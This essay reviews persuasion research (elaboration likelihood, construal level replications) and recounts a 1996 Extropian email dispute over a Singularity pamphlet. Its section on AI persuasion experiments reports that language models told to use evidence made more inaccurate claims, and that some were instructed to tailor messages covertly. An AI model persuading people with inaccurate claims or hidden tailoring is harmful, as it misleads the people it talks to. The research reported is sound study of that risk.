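Relevance did not make the arguments more memorable, either. Students could list about as many of the arguments whether or not the exam mattered to them, and the number they could list had almost no relation to whether they agreed. An advocate who checks that an audience can repeat an argument is measuring comprehension and memory, which are poor guides to acceptance.

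The researchers chose "strong" arguments that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from students in a pretest, and "weak" ones that had drawn mostly objections. So relevance widened the gap between arguments that students already found convincing and arguments that they did not. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) went back to the original research materials to address the separate question of what makes an argument convincing. An advocate needs outsiders to tell her whether her argument is strong in the pretest sense.

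The pattern also appears in advertising. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and endorsements from either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser mattered more to the rest.

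### Ten years away

Most claims about transformative technology, such as O'Neill's about space habitats and Drexler's about assemblers, have concerned something distant, like the exam that was ten years off. If listeners respond as the students did, they will judge such claims largely by who makes them. The people who dismissed the Singularity as a "geek religion" were judging the claim by its source.

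The comparison is imperfect, though. The ten-year delay made the exam irrelevant to the students only because they would have graduated by then, whereas most adults and their children will still be alive in ten years. An advocate who expects AI to do most jobs within a decade can therefore truthfully tell most listeners that it would happen to them. Chalmers's timeframe of "within centuries" doesn't support that claim.

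On a scale from 1 to 11, students in the "next year" groups rated the likelihood of the exam being introduced while they were still at the university at 5.5, around the middle, while those in the "ten years" groups rated it at 2.7. A moderate suspicion that the exam might affect them was enough to make students attend to the arguments. The listener in the earlier example, who gave the intelligence explosion a one-in-three chance, may therefore care enough to think about it.

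Under the theory, people need the ability to think about an argument as well as the motivation. Every student knew what an exam was, but an argument about machines that design better machines has several unfamiliar steps. Someone who cares about the conclusion but cannot follow the steps has to fall back on cues, such as which famous scientist is worried. Personal stakes could give that person a reason to make the effort, but would not make the steps more familiar.

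### Three kinds of involvement

An exam next year is relevant to students in the sense that it affects whether they get something they want. In 1989 the psychologists Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly pooled the existing experiments and argued that researchers had been using "involvement" to mean three different things.

*Outcome-relevant involvement*, the kind in the exam experiment, occurs when an issue affects people's chances of getting what they want. Strong arguments persuaded these people more than they persuaded uninvolved people. Weak arguments persuaded them less, but this effect was inconsistent and appeared mainly in studies by researchers close to Petty and Cacioppo. *Value-relevant involvement* comes from a link between the issue and a person's lasting values, and it made people harder to persuade. *Impression-relevant involvement* is concern about how one's opinion will look to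 others, and people who had it were slightly harder to persuade.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that the experiments on values had not separated values from other differences between people. People who care deeply about abortion, for example, usually also know more about it and hold firmer opinions, and either could explain why they are hard to persuade. This is a reasonable objection to attributing their resistance to values, but it makes little difference to a campaigner, whose audience has the values, the knowledge and the firm opinions together.

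The distinction matters for AI because a personal opening can prompt more than one kind of involvement. "Your daughter may never earn a living" concerns an outcome, but it may also touch a parent's beliefs about the dignity of work or whether the government should support people without work. Values divided readers in the nanotechnology experiment, and an advocate who tries to make an issue feel more personal could make the audience more defensive.

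Experiments on outcome-relevant involvement have had mixed results. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, called them "somewhat unstable" and proposed that relevance leads to even-handed thinking only when people have few existing ideas about the topic. Its two experiments gave this some support. If the proposal is right, a campaigner would do best to make the issue personal early, before the audience has formed opinions about AI.

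Stiff made a more basic criticism in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*. He preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory that people's capacity for attention grows as a task demands more of it. An involved listener might then consider both the arguments and the speaker's credentials, instead of relying mostly on one of them. The exam results don't rule this out, since expert sources were still slightly more persuasive when the exam was a year away, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

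### A replication, a repair and a reply

Doubts about the theory grew in 2016, when Many Labs 3, a project in which many universities repeated ten published effects with the same materials, retested a 1983 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Katherine Morris. The 1983 study compared people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", with people who do not. It did not vary personal relevance, but the theory makes a similar prediction for both: argument quality should matter more to people who enjoy thinking, just as it should matter more to people whom an issue affects. Many Labs 3, with more than 3,000 participants, did not find this interaction between enjoyment of thinking and argument quality.

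Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu answered with an experiment in 2017. They suspected the project had weakened the test, for example by shortening the messages and the questionnaire, so they ran its version alongside one they considered better. The interaction appeared in their version but not in the project's.

Members of the Many Labs team then tested both versions on 1,219 people at nine sites. The improved version again produced the interaction, but the effect was much smaller than the one Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found. The new data did not clearly show that the improved version worked better than the one it was meant to fix.

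The effect is probably real, but smaller than the early experiments suggested and easy to miss. The exam experiment had about 18 students in each group, and studies that small tend to exaggerate any effect they detect, because only large differences reach statistical significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, and an advocate should not expect a gap of 1.1 standard deviations between good and bad arguments with a real audience.

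### Self-interest and policy

Anyone who relies on personal stakes also assumes that people who stand to lose from something will oppose it. The exam experiment does not support that assumption. Although an exam is a nuisance for whoever has to sit it, the students who supported it most had just learned that they might have to. Relevance had made them listen more carefully, and the arguments they heard were in favour. Among the students who heard no recording, those who read that the exam was coming next year were not clearly more hostile than those who read that it was ten years off, but with 18 students only a very large difference would have shown up.

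In 1990 David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed survey research and concluded that material self-interest usually has little effect on Americans' views on policy. Party loyalty, ideology and attitudes to social groups predicted those views much better. For example, when courts ordered busing to desegregate schools, white parents whose own children might be bused were hardly more opposed to it than other white adults. Racial attitudes and ideology predicted opposition well.

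This result is surprising, and people tend to resist it. One possible explanation for the result is that a single voter's view on busing will not change where her child goes to school, so she loses little by holding the view that fits her values. Another is that people often cannot tell which policy would benefit them. For example, a tax cut may save a family money but also lead to the closure of its local library.

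Self-interest does affect people's policy views when the stakes are large and the link to the policy is obvious. Sears and Funk themselves pointed to homeowners in the Californian campaign to cut property taxes. Donald Green and Ann Gerken found in 1989 that smokers were much more opposed than non-smokers to smoking restrictions and higher cigarette taxes, though the two groups otherwise had fairly similar politics. The cost of a cigarette tax is obvious to smokers. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley added experimental evidence in 2001. They found that self-interest mattered more among people who had a clear stake in a policy, and more still when the survey had first prompted them to think about their own costs and benefits.

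The last finding supports personal-stakes framing, because campaigners can remind people of what they stand to gain or lose. But the reminder needs a clear stake. A farmer in 1938 could see what the electric line would do for him and what he had to pay. Workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete have a large stake in AI, but it isn't obvious which policy would protect them. A limit on AI might save an accountant's job, or it might send the work to a country without such a limit. The research on self-interest suggests that until someone connects her stake to a policy, the accountant will choose her position on AI as she chooses most others, by her party and her values.

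Personal stakes could still affect how important an issue seems to people. Sears and Funk mainly studied which side people take, and someone whose job is at risk could rank the issue higher without changing her mind about what the government should do.

### Thinking about distant things

The exam experiment used delay to make the issue irrelevant. According to construal level theory, a more ambitious theory that Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s, distance itself makes people think more abstractly, even about events that will certainly affect them. This psychological distance can be in time or space, between oneself and other people, or between what is likely and what is merely possible.

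In the standard illustration, wedding guests think about love and celebration a year ahead, but by the day before they are thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

Distance may make people think more abstractly, though the evidence for this has become much weaker. If it does, that would help explain why people feel no need to do anything in particular about an intelligence explosion, which is uncertain, distant in time and usually described as happening to "humanity". Advocates of transformative technology could then make it feel closer by mentioning a date, a town and a person their audience knows.

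In a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope, 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each one, they chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). People who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, there would be about a 74% chance that a random person thinking about next year would choose more abstract descriptions than one thinking about tomorrow.

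Hundreds of published experiments followed, but hardly anyone outside the original laboratories tried to repeat them. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two studies of likelihood, with 115 and 120 people compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect in either. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues then reported a far larger test in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025). Seventy-eight laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, with about 2,900 for each kind of distance.

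| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Someone very like or unlike themselves | No suitable original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or 5% chance of moving | No suitable original | 0.03 |

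Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was barely so. People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. With an effect of this size, the 74% falls to about 52%. A new study would need nearly 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it, and the typical study in this literature had 70.

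People chose fewer abstract descriptions for someone unlike themselves, the opposite of the predicted effect of social distance. Calderon and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the questionnaire. Many of the abstract descriptions also sound nicer ("securing the house" is more admirable than "putting a key in the lock"), and people chose the nicer description more readily for someone like themselves. Adjusting for this eliminated the effect of social distance and slightly raised the effect of time, to 0.12.

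Defenders of the theory dispute this conclusion. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, criticized it for inattentive participants, poor translations, participants answering in a non-native language, and weak or confusing instructions. It also reported a new study in which distance in time did have an effect.

Some of these complaints are easier to check than others. A high share of participants, about 17%, failed a question about the instructions they had just read, but excluding them did not change the estimate for time. If bad translations were hiding a real effect, the effects would be expected to vary by country or language, but no such variation was detected. Participants clearly saw next year as further off than tomorrow, although the commentary disputes that the questions about this measured the right thing. A second commentary,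 *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raised points about design and argued against treating such results as a simple pass or fail for a theory.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), an independent project, randomly selected 20 published studies and repeated each with 2.5 times as many people, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, which makes it harder to blame the failures on one questionnaire.

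A weaker form of the theory may survive, in which distance in time makes people think very slightly more abstractly. An effect that small cannot explain why the public has been slow to respond to predictions about AI. Distance may still reduce concern or action in some other way, since choosing between two descriptions of locking a door is very different from worrying about something or voting on it. People may discount a distant danger because they expect someone to deal with it first, or because they doubt the predicted date. Climate researchers have tested the effect of nearness directly, using messages about real local harm.

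### Messages written for one person

If relevance helps a good argument, tailoring the message to each person might help more. Tailoring used to be too expensive to do well, but language models have made it cheap, and several experiments since 2024 have measured what it adds.

The largest of these experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalised the models in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the other two, they trained the model on such information along with details like age, gender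 and party.

Conversations without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added much more, raising the effect to 10.60 points from 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on more psychological techniques were less effective than the instruction to use facts and evidence. Two of them did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: arguing from the other person's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening sympathetically and exchanging experiences.

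The models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate, which qualifies the apparent advantage of argument over tailoring. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants were responding to what looked like evidence, and they had little chance to check it in a nine-minute conversation.

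Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two smaller experiments in the United States, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on how schools should handle controversial topics (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Some people read one generic message, while others read a message GPT-4 had written using details such as their age, religion, income, occupation and politics. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or used "motivational interviewing", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

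Most of the treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic message did about as well as anything else. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more between treatments, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43. The British and American results on tailoring are therefore consistent.

The two teams drew nearly opposite lessons about the elaboration likelihood model. Argyle and colleagues used conversation to make people think harder, but it persuaded no better than a single message, so they suggested that the theory may need revising. Hackenburg and colleagues cited the theory in support of their result, because it allows that substantive information can persuade. They also found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

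Neither experiment tests the theory closely. The theory predicts that more thought makes the quality of the arguments matter more, not that it always increases agreement, and neither team gave people deliberately weak arguments for comparison. Argyle and colleagues also warn that results might differ with longer conversations or with people who have more personal reason to think.

A message can be tailored to a listener without mentioning her stakes. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to use what it knew about people but not to mention it. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with language models* gave its model a similar instruction, so that readers would not notice the tailoring. Under that rule, a model can choose arguments that a 50-year-old nurse might like, but it cannot tell her what will happen to nurses. The generic messages could still mention jobs, bills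 and schools. These experiments show that a persuader gains little from knowing who is listening, but they leave open how much she gains from talking about things that affect most people.

Other results favor tailoring more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more to the politicians who used them. But these ratings don't measure whether people changed their minds, and people may rate messages highly because they already agree with them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* compared the model with human debaters. When GPT-4 had demographic details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. That is a large advantage over people, but it doesn't show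 how much the details would add to a large model with the best generic instructions.

The evidence is still thin in places. Most experiments with AI-written persuasion have used one message for everybody, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that some studies find tailored messages do better, while other large ones find that tailoring adds little.

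Tailored messages can also backfire when they reach the wrong readers. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Messages tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while those tailored to a different kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both. Readers who can tell that an appeal was meant for someone else may find it less relevant than a generic one. Someone arguing about AI in a private conversation can first find out whether the other person has children, but a televised speech about a child who started school this year also reaches people who have none.

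## The Singularity pamphlet of 1996 and the dispute over it

In November 1996 a few members of an email list tried to plan a single message about superhuman intelligence for strangers. They disagreed about whether it should promote the theory or appeal to the reader's own prospects, and their emails survive in the list's archive. The idea they wanted to spread came from Vernor Vinge, who had presented it to a much narrower audience.

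### A paper for engineers

Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. The paper has an abstract, 30 numbered sources and a forecast specific enough to test, in which Vinge says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The style is relaxed, though. The sources include *Dune*, and in one entry Vinge asks readers to help him find where he had read something.

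The subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but the argument begins with computer hardware and gets to survival only later. Vinge first argues that nobody can prevent the Singularity or safely confine a superhuman machine, and then, about halfway through, discusses how bad things could get. He gives extinction one sentence and adds that it may not be the scariest possibility. He brings up immortality near the end, but says that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

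In one paragraph on work, Vinge wrote that he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs as the Singularity approached, until truly productive work belonged to a small and shrinking elite. He mentioned this as a sign that the larger event was coming. A general audience might have wanted him to start with jobs.

Vinge listed projects for computer scientists, such as letting people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams and improving the links between nerves and artificial limbs. An engineer in his audience at the symposium could have started one of these, but the list gave readers outside the field nothing to work on.

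Vinge had first put the idea in print ten years earlier, in an opinion piece for the magazine Omni, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The 1993 paper reached a wider readership that winter, when Whole Earth Review printed a slightly changed version. In what appears to be the magazine text, *Technological Singularity*, he dropped the words "I argue in this paper that" from the second sentence, so that it stated as fact that people were on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life.

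### Immortality in the Sunday paper

The pamphlet's planners were Extropians, a group of transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. According to *The Extropian Creed*, Max More and T. O. Morrow started the magazine Extropy in 1988 with 50 copies, and the email list followed in 1991. The group was still small when the Observer, a British newspaper, made it a cover story in March 1995. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, put it at about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people following the list.

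McClellan opens with a young man called Jay Prime Positive, who is choosing the body he wants after "uploading", or copying his mind into a computer. He then turns to his readers, who may not feel in great physical shape themselves. The article, which never uses the word "Singularity", also covers tiny robots that clean arteries and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. One member had signed up for cryonics after a car crash. Another, Romana Machado, had a web page listing five things anyone could do right away, from looking after body and mind to planning their finances and buying a cryonics contract.

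The Extropians had plenty of personal material, which won them a cover story but not much belief. The article's introduction calls them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan was kinder in the text. He found it hard not to dismiss them as "techno-nuts" but pointed out that scientists in respectable laboratories discussed the same ideas. More told him that nothing they proposed needed new physics, and that they followed a chain of reasoning further than most people would. This is close to what Yudkowsky later called inferential distance. Six days later, the Ottawa Citizen printed a shorter version, *Up, up and away*, which kept Jay's plans for several bodies and cut More's remark about reasoning.

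The journalists chose this emphasis, but the Extropians' own introduction was similar. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* covers uploading in question 14 and the Singularity in question 24.

### A letter to Marc Andreessen

On 23 November 1996 a list member, Gregory Sullivan (1996), posted an excerpt from a Fortune profile of Marc Andreessen, a founder of the browser company Netscape. Andreessen had told the magazine that there was "no reason death should happen" and no reason people shouldn't design exactly the bodies they wanted. Chris Hind (1996) suggested introducing him to the Extropians. Two days later Yudkowsky (1996), who was 17, addressed a letter to Andreessen in *Nanotechnology*.

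Andreessen had been talking about death and the body. Yudkowsky treated that as something he already knew and gave him a six-step "Quick Intro To The Singularity" instead. It estimates that the human brain performs 10^17 operations a second, while computers in 1996 performed 10^12. Yudkowsky left out the arithmetic. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings, so if computers double in power every 18 months, they would match the brain in 25 years, towards the end of 2021.

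From then on the computers do the research. They still need 18 months to double their power, but these are now 18 *subjective* months, as the machines experience time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months on the calendar, and the one after that four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

Computing power therefore "goes to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers, or in about 2025.

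The calculation tacitly assumes that a machine with as many operations per second as a brain can do research as well as a person, and that manufacturing never causes delays. Yudkowsky told Andreessen, half joking, that the arguments were "actually totally implausible" and sent him to a web page for the longer version. The year 2025 has passed without the end of human history, though Vinge's range runs to 2030.

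Yudkowsky came back to what Andreessen had talked about only after the six steps. He wrote that people who could redesign their bodies could also redesign their minds, and then think millions of times faster and feel happy whenever they wanted.

### "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough"

Two days later somebody on the list proposed spreading Extropian ideas like a wildfire. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, suggested that the idea of the Singularity would spread faster alone, because it was a smaller "meme" that people could more easily grasp and remember. The biologist Richard Dawkins had coined "meme" for an idea or habit that passes from person to person, somewhat as a gene passes from parent to child. Yudkowsky asked for an outline that any Extropian could turn into an article, letter or pamphlet, so it could appear in many places "with multiple spins".

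His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". The end of history would grab attention, and the date would make it feel immediate. The last four words would separate the claim from religious prophecies and from what he called "tired doomsday memes". His example of such a meme was the greenhouse effect.

The outline had 15 points. When Yudkowsky explained them later that evening, nearly every reason he gave was about how a reader would react.

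| Point | Yudkowsky's reason for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Computers double in power every two subjective years | The easiest argument to understand; catches attention |
| 2. Recursive intelligence amplification | Another easy argument |
| 3. Definition of "Singularity" | A snappy name and a simple definition help it spread |
| 4. Is this a good thing? Names of the factions | "First thing that occurs to everyone: Will it affect me?" |
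| 5. The doomsday faction | Most people's first reaction, and possibly right; a threat holds attention |
| 6. The uploading faction | Calms that reaction, makes the Singularity attractive and helps avoid a ban on nanotechnology |
| 7. Introduction to nanotechnology | Perhaps the best way to show the upheaval instead of asserting it |
| 8. Nearness of nanotechnology | Short-term threats and goals get more attention |
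| 9. Nanotechnology replaces the economy | Shows human society being replaced |
| 10. The grey goo problem | Readers have a right to know, and the threat may grab them |
| 11. Intelligence amplification | Essential, but hard to convey |
| 12. Runaway feedback | The same |
| 13. Human society replaced: the end of history | Shows that this is no petty idea |
| 14. An interim meaning of life | An idea sticks if other beliefs come to depend on it |
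| 15. Summary: history is about to end | The form in which the idea should spread |

Yudkowsky knew what a newcomer would ask, but he put that question fourth, under the heading "Is this a good thing?", which is a different question from "Will it affect me?" A reader could learn what two factions thought about the fate of humanity, but not what would happen to an individual, such as a dental nurse in Ohio. Points 6 and 9 could have been personal, since one is about living in a computer and the other about everybody's livelihood. But Yudkowsky said he included the economy to show society being replaced, and he did not mention anyone's job.

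Still, he didn't think that logic alone would persuade the public. He also wanted a threat, a near date and a catchy name. He had thought hard about how to get people's attention, but much less about what they would want once he had it.

### Objections to the claims

Hal Finney (1996), a programmer on the list, replied about four hours after the proposal, in the first of several posts titled *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. He found the outline plausible as a "big picture" but doubted much of its content. He thought AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s. Uploading would require breakthroughs in many fields, and experiments that might put conscious minds through something horrifying. In nanotechnology, it would be very hard to build one of Drexler's assemblers without already having one. He also argued that if nobody could understand life after the Singularity, nobody could say whether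 it would be more meaningful.

Finney also pointed out that if everyone thinks ten times as fast, ten times as much happens in a year, but nobody notices a difference. The same applies to the calculation in the Andreessen letter. For the machines, computers keep doubling every 18 months forever, and only someone who stays at ordinary human speed sees the whole series squeezed into three years. Whether you see an explosion depends on whether you think at machine speed or human speed, so this technical objection also leads back to the newcomer's question.

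Yudkowsky replied, "Thanks, but no thanks." He argued that such objections made sense only to people who already understood the idea, so they had no place in an introduction. He wanted help with the choice and order of the points, "NOT NOT NOT the ideas themselves", because the sole goal was to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP".

He had a point, since an introduction that answers every objection has no room to introduce its subject. But his own proposal had asked which objections the pamphlet *must* counter, and some of Finney's, such as why the date should be 2025, would occur to readers with no background. Yudkowsky was bolder about the date elsewhere than in his title. He told Finney that the changes could quite possibly come before the turn of the century, and that he had already written this on his website.

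### Kennita Watson's advice

Kennita Watson (1996) went through the outline point by point and gave Yudkowsky the kind of criticism he had asked for. She was a technical writer and long-standing Libertarian Party member who had run for office several times, so she had practice explaining unpopular ideas to strangers.

The term "subjective years", in the first point, would need explaining. Yudkowsky called intelligence amplification easy in point 2 and hard in point 11, and Watson thought it was easy if he started with something like a chip that connects to your brain and helps you calculate or remember. For more ideas she recommended *The Gentle Seduction*, a book of stories by Marc Stiegler. In the title story, a woman recoils at the thought of a computer in her head but comes to accept it through a series of small, useful steps. The story covers much of the same ground as the outline but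 starts from one person's wishes.

She was already an Extropian who wanted to live for ever, but she liked having a body and was not tempted by uploading. She wanted the pamphlet to say that the economy would be "transformed" into one based on abundance, whereas Yudkowsky had written that it would be replaced. She would have left out grey goo and listed the doomsday faction second of three, where readers would notice it least.

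She objected mainly to the ending. Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the interim meaning of life was to reach the Singularity as soon as possible, but his description did not make her eager to get there. She wanted him to explain how people's lives would be "incredibly, even unimaginably enriched". She thought an announcement that history was about to end would get lost among the street-corner prophets of the approaching millennium. Worse, the slogan might survive without the explanation and inspire "some nut, or some group of nuts" to try to kill everyone. She had some reason to worry, since Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected an apocalypse, had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But that attack doesn't show that a pamphlet about computers would have led to anything similar.

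Part of Watson's advice is hard to follow, and she partly saw why. She wanted Yudkowsky to show people a better life, but also told him he couldn't "show" anything, because the whole point of the Singularity was that nobody knew what lay beyond it. The next morning, Yudkowsky made the same point about fiction, saying that nobody can write a character more intelligent than the author. He quoted a rejection letter in which the editor John Campbell told Vinge that no one could write the story he was attempting.

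If the Singularity is the point beyond which prediction fails, anyone who promises a reader a particular life beyond it contradicts the theory. An advocate can avoid this contradiction by describing what comes before, such as Watson's memory chip or the lost jobs in Vinge's paper. But that is a personal case only for the approach to the Singularity, and the reader may reasonably want the chip without wanting the Singularity.

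### Readers who check

Damien Sullivan joined in under the name Twirlip of Greymist (1996), adapted from one of Vinge's novels. He asked whether Yudkowsky was trying to reach the masses or "sophisticated technical people". When he learned that the intended audience was most of humanity, he wondered what peasants in Bangladesh would think of the pamphlet. He also objected to point 1, which he thought was the easiest to understand and the easiest to doubt.

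Yudkowsky answered in capitals that this was memetic engineering, not philosophy. Sullivan told him he was missing the point, because the people most worth reaching were also the most likely to think about what they read. If they found it silly to extend a computing trend that far, Sullivan argued, they would hold it against everything that followed. He added that he had a "bias toward truth and honesty", and that lying was best kept for material gain.

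Yudkowsky believed in the Singularity, so he wasn't proposing to lie. But he had just sent Andreessen a version of the same computing argument with a note calling it implausible, and he now wanted to open with it because it was easy to follow. Sullivan was right to see a problem in that. The 1981 exam experiment gives his view some support, since its weak arguments did best with uninvolved students who thought an expert had made them. A pamphlet by a 17-year-old would not have had an expert's credibility.

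Sullivan's and Watson's objections depend on each other. If Watson's changes had made readers feel that the Singularity would happen to them, more readers would have examined the computing argument closely, and two of the first people to do so were unconvinced.

Sullivan also worried about who would respond. He thought he might survive a Singularity brought about by "nice" people, but probably not one brought about by Nazis or paranoid survivalists. A message that spread quickly among the wrong people could therefore be worse for him than one that failed.

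### What Yudkowsky conceded

The next afternoon Yudkowsky thanked a correspondent for "the only practical advice" he had received so far. The correspondent had called the idea of an end to history gripping but "repulsive", saying that most people associate endings with grief, and had told him to write about "new beginnings" instead. Yudkowsky agreed, and was delighted that somebody was thinking about psychology. His only reservation was that "new beginnings" might sound like the New Age movement.

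He also agreed not to bring up life without a body unless he had a good reason. He would talk about upgrades without mentioning anything people would lose.

Yudkowsky had more trouble with the correspondent's last point: "People want to be at the helm, not overrun by a juggernaut." He could think of no way round that "without just plain lying", and settled for promising that "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination".

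Swapping "end" for "beginning" is honest if both descriptions are fair. The remark about the helm is different, because Yudkowsky thought the reader's fear was more or less correct. His new wording suggested people in command of great powers, and he seems to have chosen it because he couldn't truthfully say that they would be in control. AI campaigners still argue over how much of what they believe to put in a first message.

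A correspondent called memetic engineering "functionally equivalent to 'sales'" and suggested that Yudkowsky study what had made Hitler's message spread. Yudkowsky said he knew how it had worked and would not put self-righteousness into the Singularity meme, even if the meme died out as a result. But if the meme was going to turn self-righteous anyway, he said, he might add just enough self-righteousness to keep out any other kind.

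### Other Extropians object

By 2 December some members were fed up. In *Singularity-worship*, Forste (1996) was distressed that discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity", and of how to spread memes, had taken over the list. Forste wrote that nobody agreed on what the Singularity was, when it would come, or whether it would be a good thing. The members had read the longer arguments and were used to strange ideas, but to some of them the Singularity still sounded like a religious prophecy.

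Yudkowsky replied that his critics had missed the most important aspect: "we don't need to think about what happens afterward, just how to get there." This was unlikely to satisfy someone who wanted to know what would happen to her. On reflection the next day, he saw why his frequent claim that "the Powers", his name for superhuman minds, would be ethical sounded like pure faith. He had based it on many pages of reasoning about how minds choose their goals, but nobody on the list could have known that. He had given them the conclusion without the steps, a mistake he described 11 years later in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*.

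The members also disagreed about how believing in the Singularity would affect people's behavior. Peter McCluskey said that the Singularity was one of the most powerful motivators possible, because it let him imagine one person making the difference between friendly and hostile machines. Anders Sandberg (1996) guessed that the responsibility would instead scare 95% of people, and that most would probably ask their politicians to make sure the Singularity never happened. McCluskey had admitted that the idea made him more complacent about cryonics research, and Eugene Leitl (1996) took this as proof that the idea was already doing harm.

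Sandberg's 95% was a guess, and McCluskey could speak only for himself. Nearly every other claim in the dispute was also a guess or a personal reaction, because nobody showed the outline to an audience and the critics were not typical of one. Watson hoped to live for ever and still disliked the thought of losing her body, so most outsiders would probably dislike it too, but she had no more data on outsiders than Yudkowsky did. The emails are good evidence of what a small group of advocates thought about persuasion in 1996, including that they knew about the personal question, but not of whether "new beginnings" would have persuaded more readers than "history ends".

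Kathryn Aegis (1996), who knew some political organisers, came closest to suggesting a remedy. Late in December she told the list that memetic engineering already had an ordinary name, "activism". She wrote that it took planning and a team, and that it helped to have someone who connected with people by understanding their hopes and fears.

A different Extropian pamphlet did reach the public when it went by post to first-year students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1997. The humour magazine there, Voo Doo, answered with a crude parody that addresses lonely, gifted students who dream of colonising space and tells them to get a life. If the parody follows the original at all closely, the pamphlet began with the reader's own feelings. The parody shows that somebody paid attention to the pamphlet, but it is weak evidence of how most students reacted.

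### The specialists' turn

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea so that it would be properly examined (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). They included I. J. Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people commented, Vinge responded, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later published eight people's comments as a book chapter with the same title.

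The participants had trouble agreeing on what they were discussing, even in a setting that should have been ideal for a theory-first argument. They had the background and the motivation to follow every step. Hanson complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He had tried to keep to Vinge's version to avoid what he called an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

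Yudkowsky thought that Vinge's idea was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws". He wrote that people could debate a specific design for a self-improving AI, or the Singularity as depicted in a particular novel or story, such as "The Gentle Seduction", but that without examples they could only trade analogies. When Hanson objected that he wanted to discuss only Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that Vinge had merely noticed.

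Watson had recommended the same story as a way of reaching ordinary readers, but Yudkowsky now wanted it because specialists could find mistakes in it. To write a story about one woman and her implants, the author has to say what the technology does, in what order, and why anybody would accept it, and a critic can attack each of those claims. Concrete detail is therefore useful to specialists as well as to people who can't follow an abstract argument. It may also persuade people for bad reasons, since a vivid scene can make an unlikely event feel likely.

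### "Breaker of Dreams"

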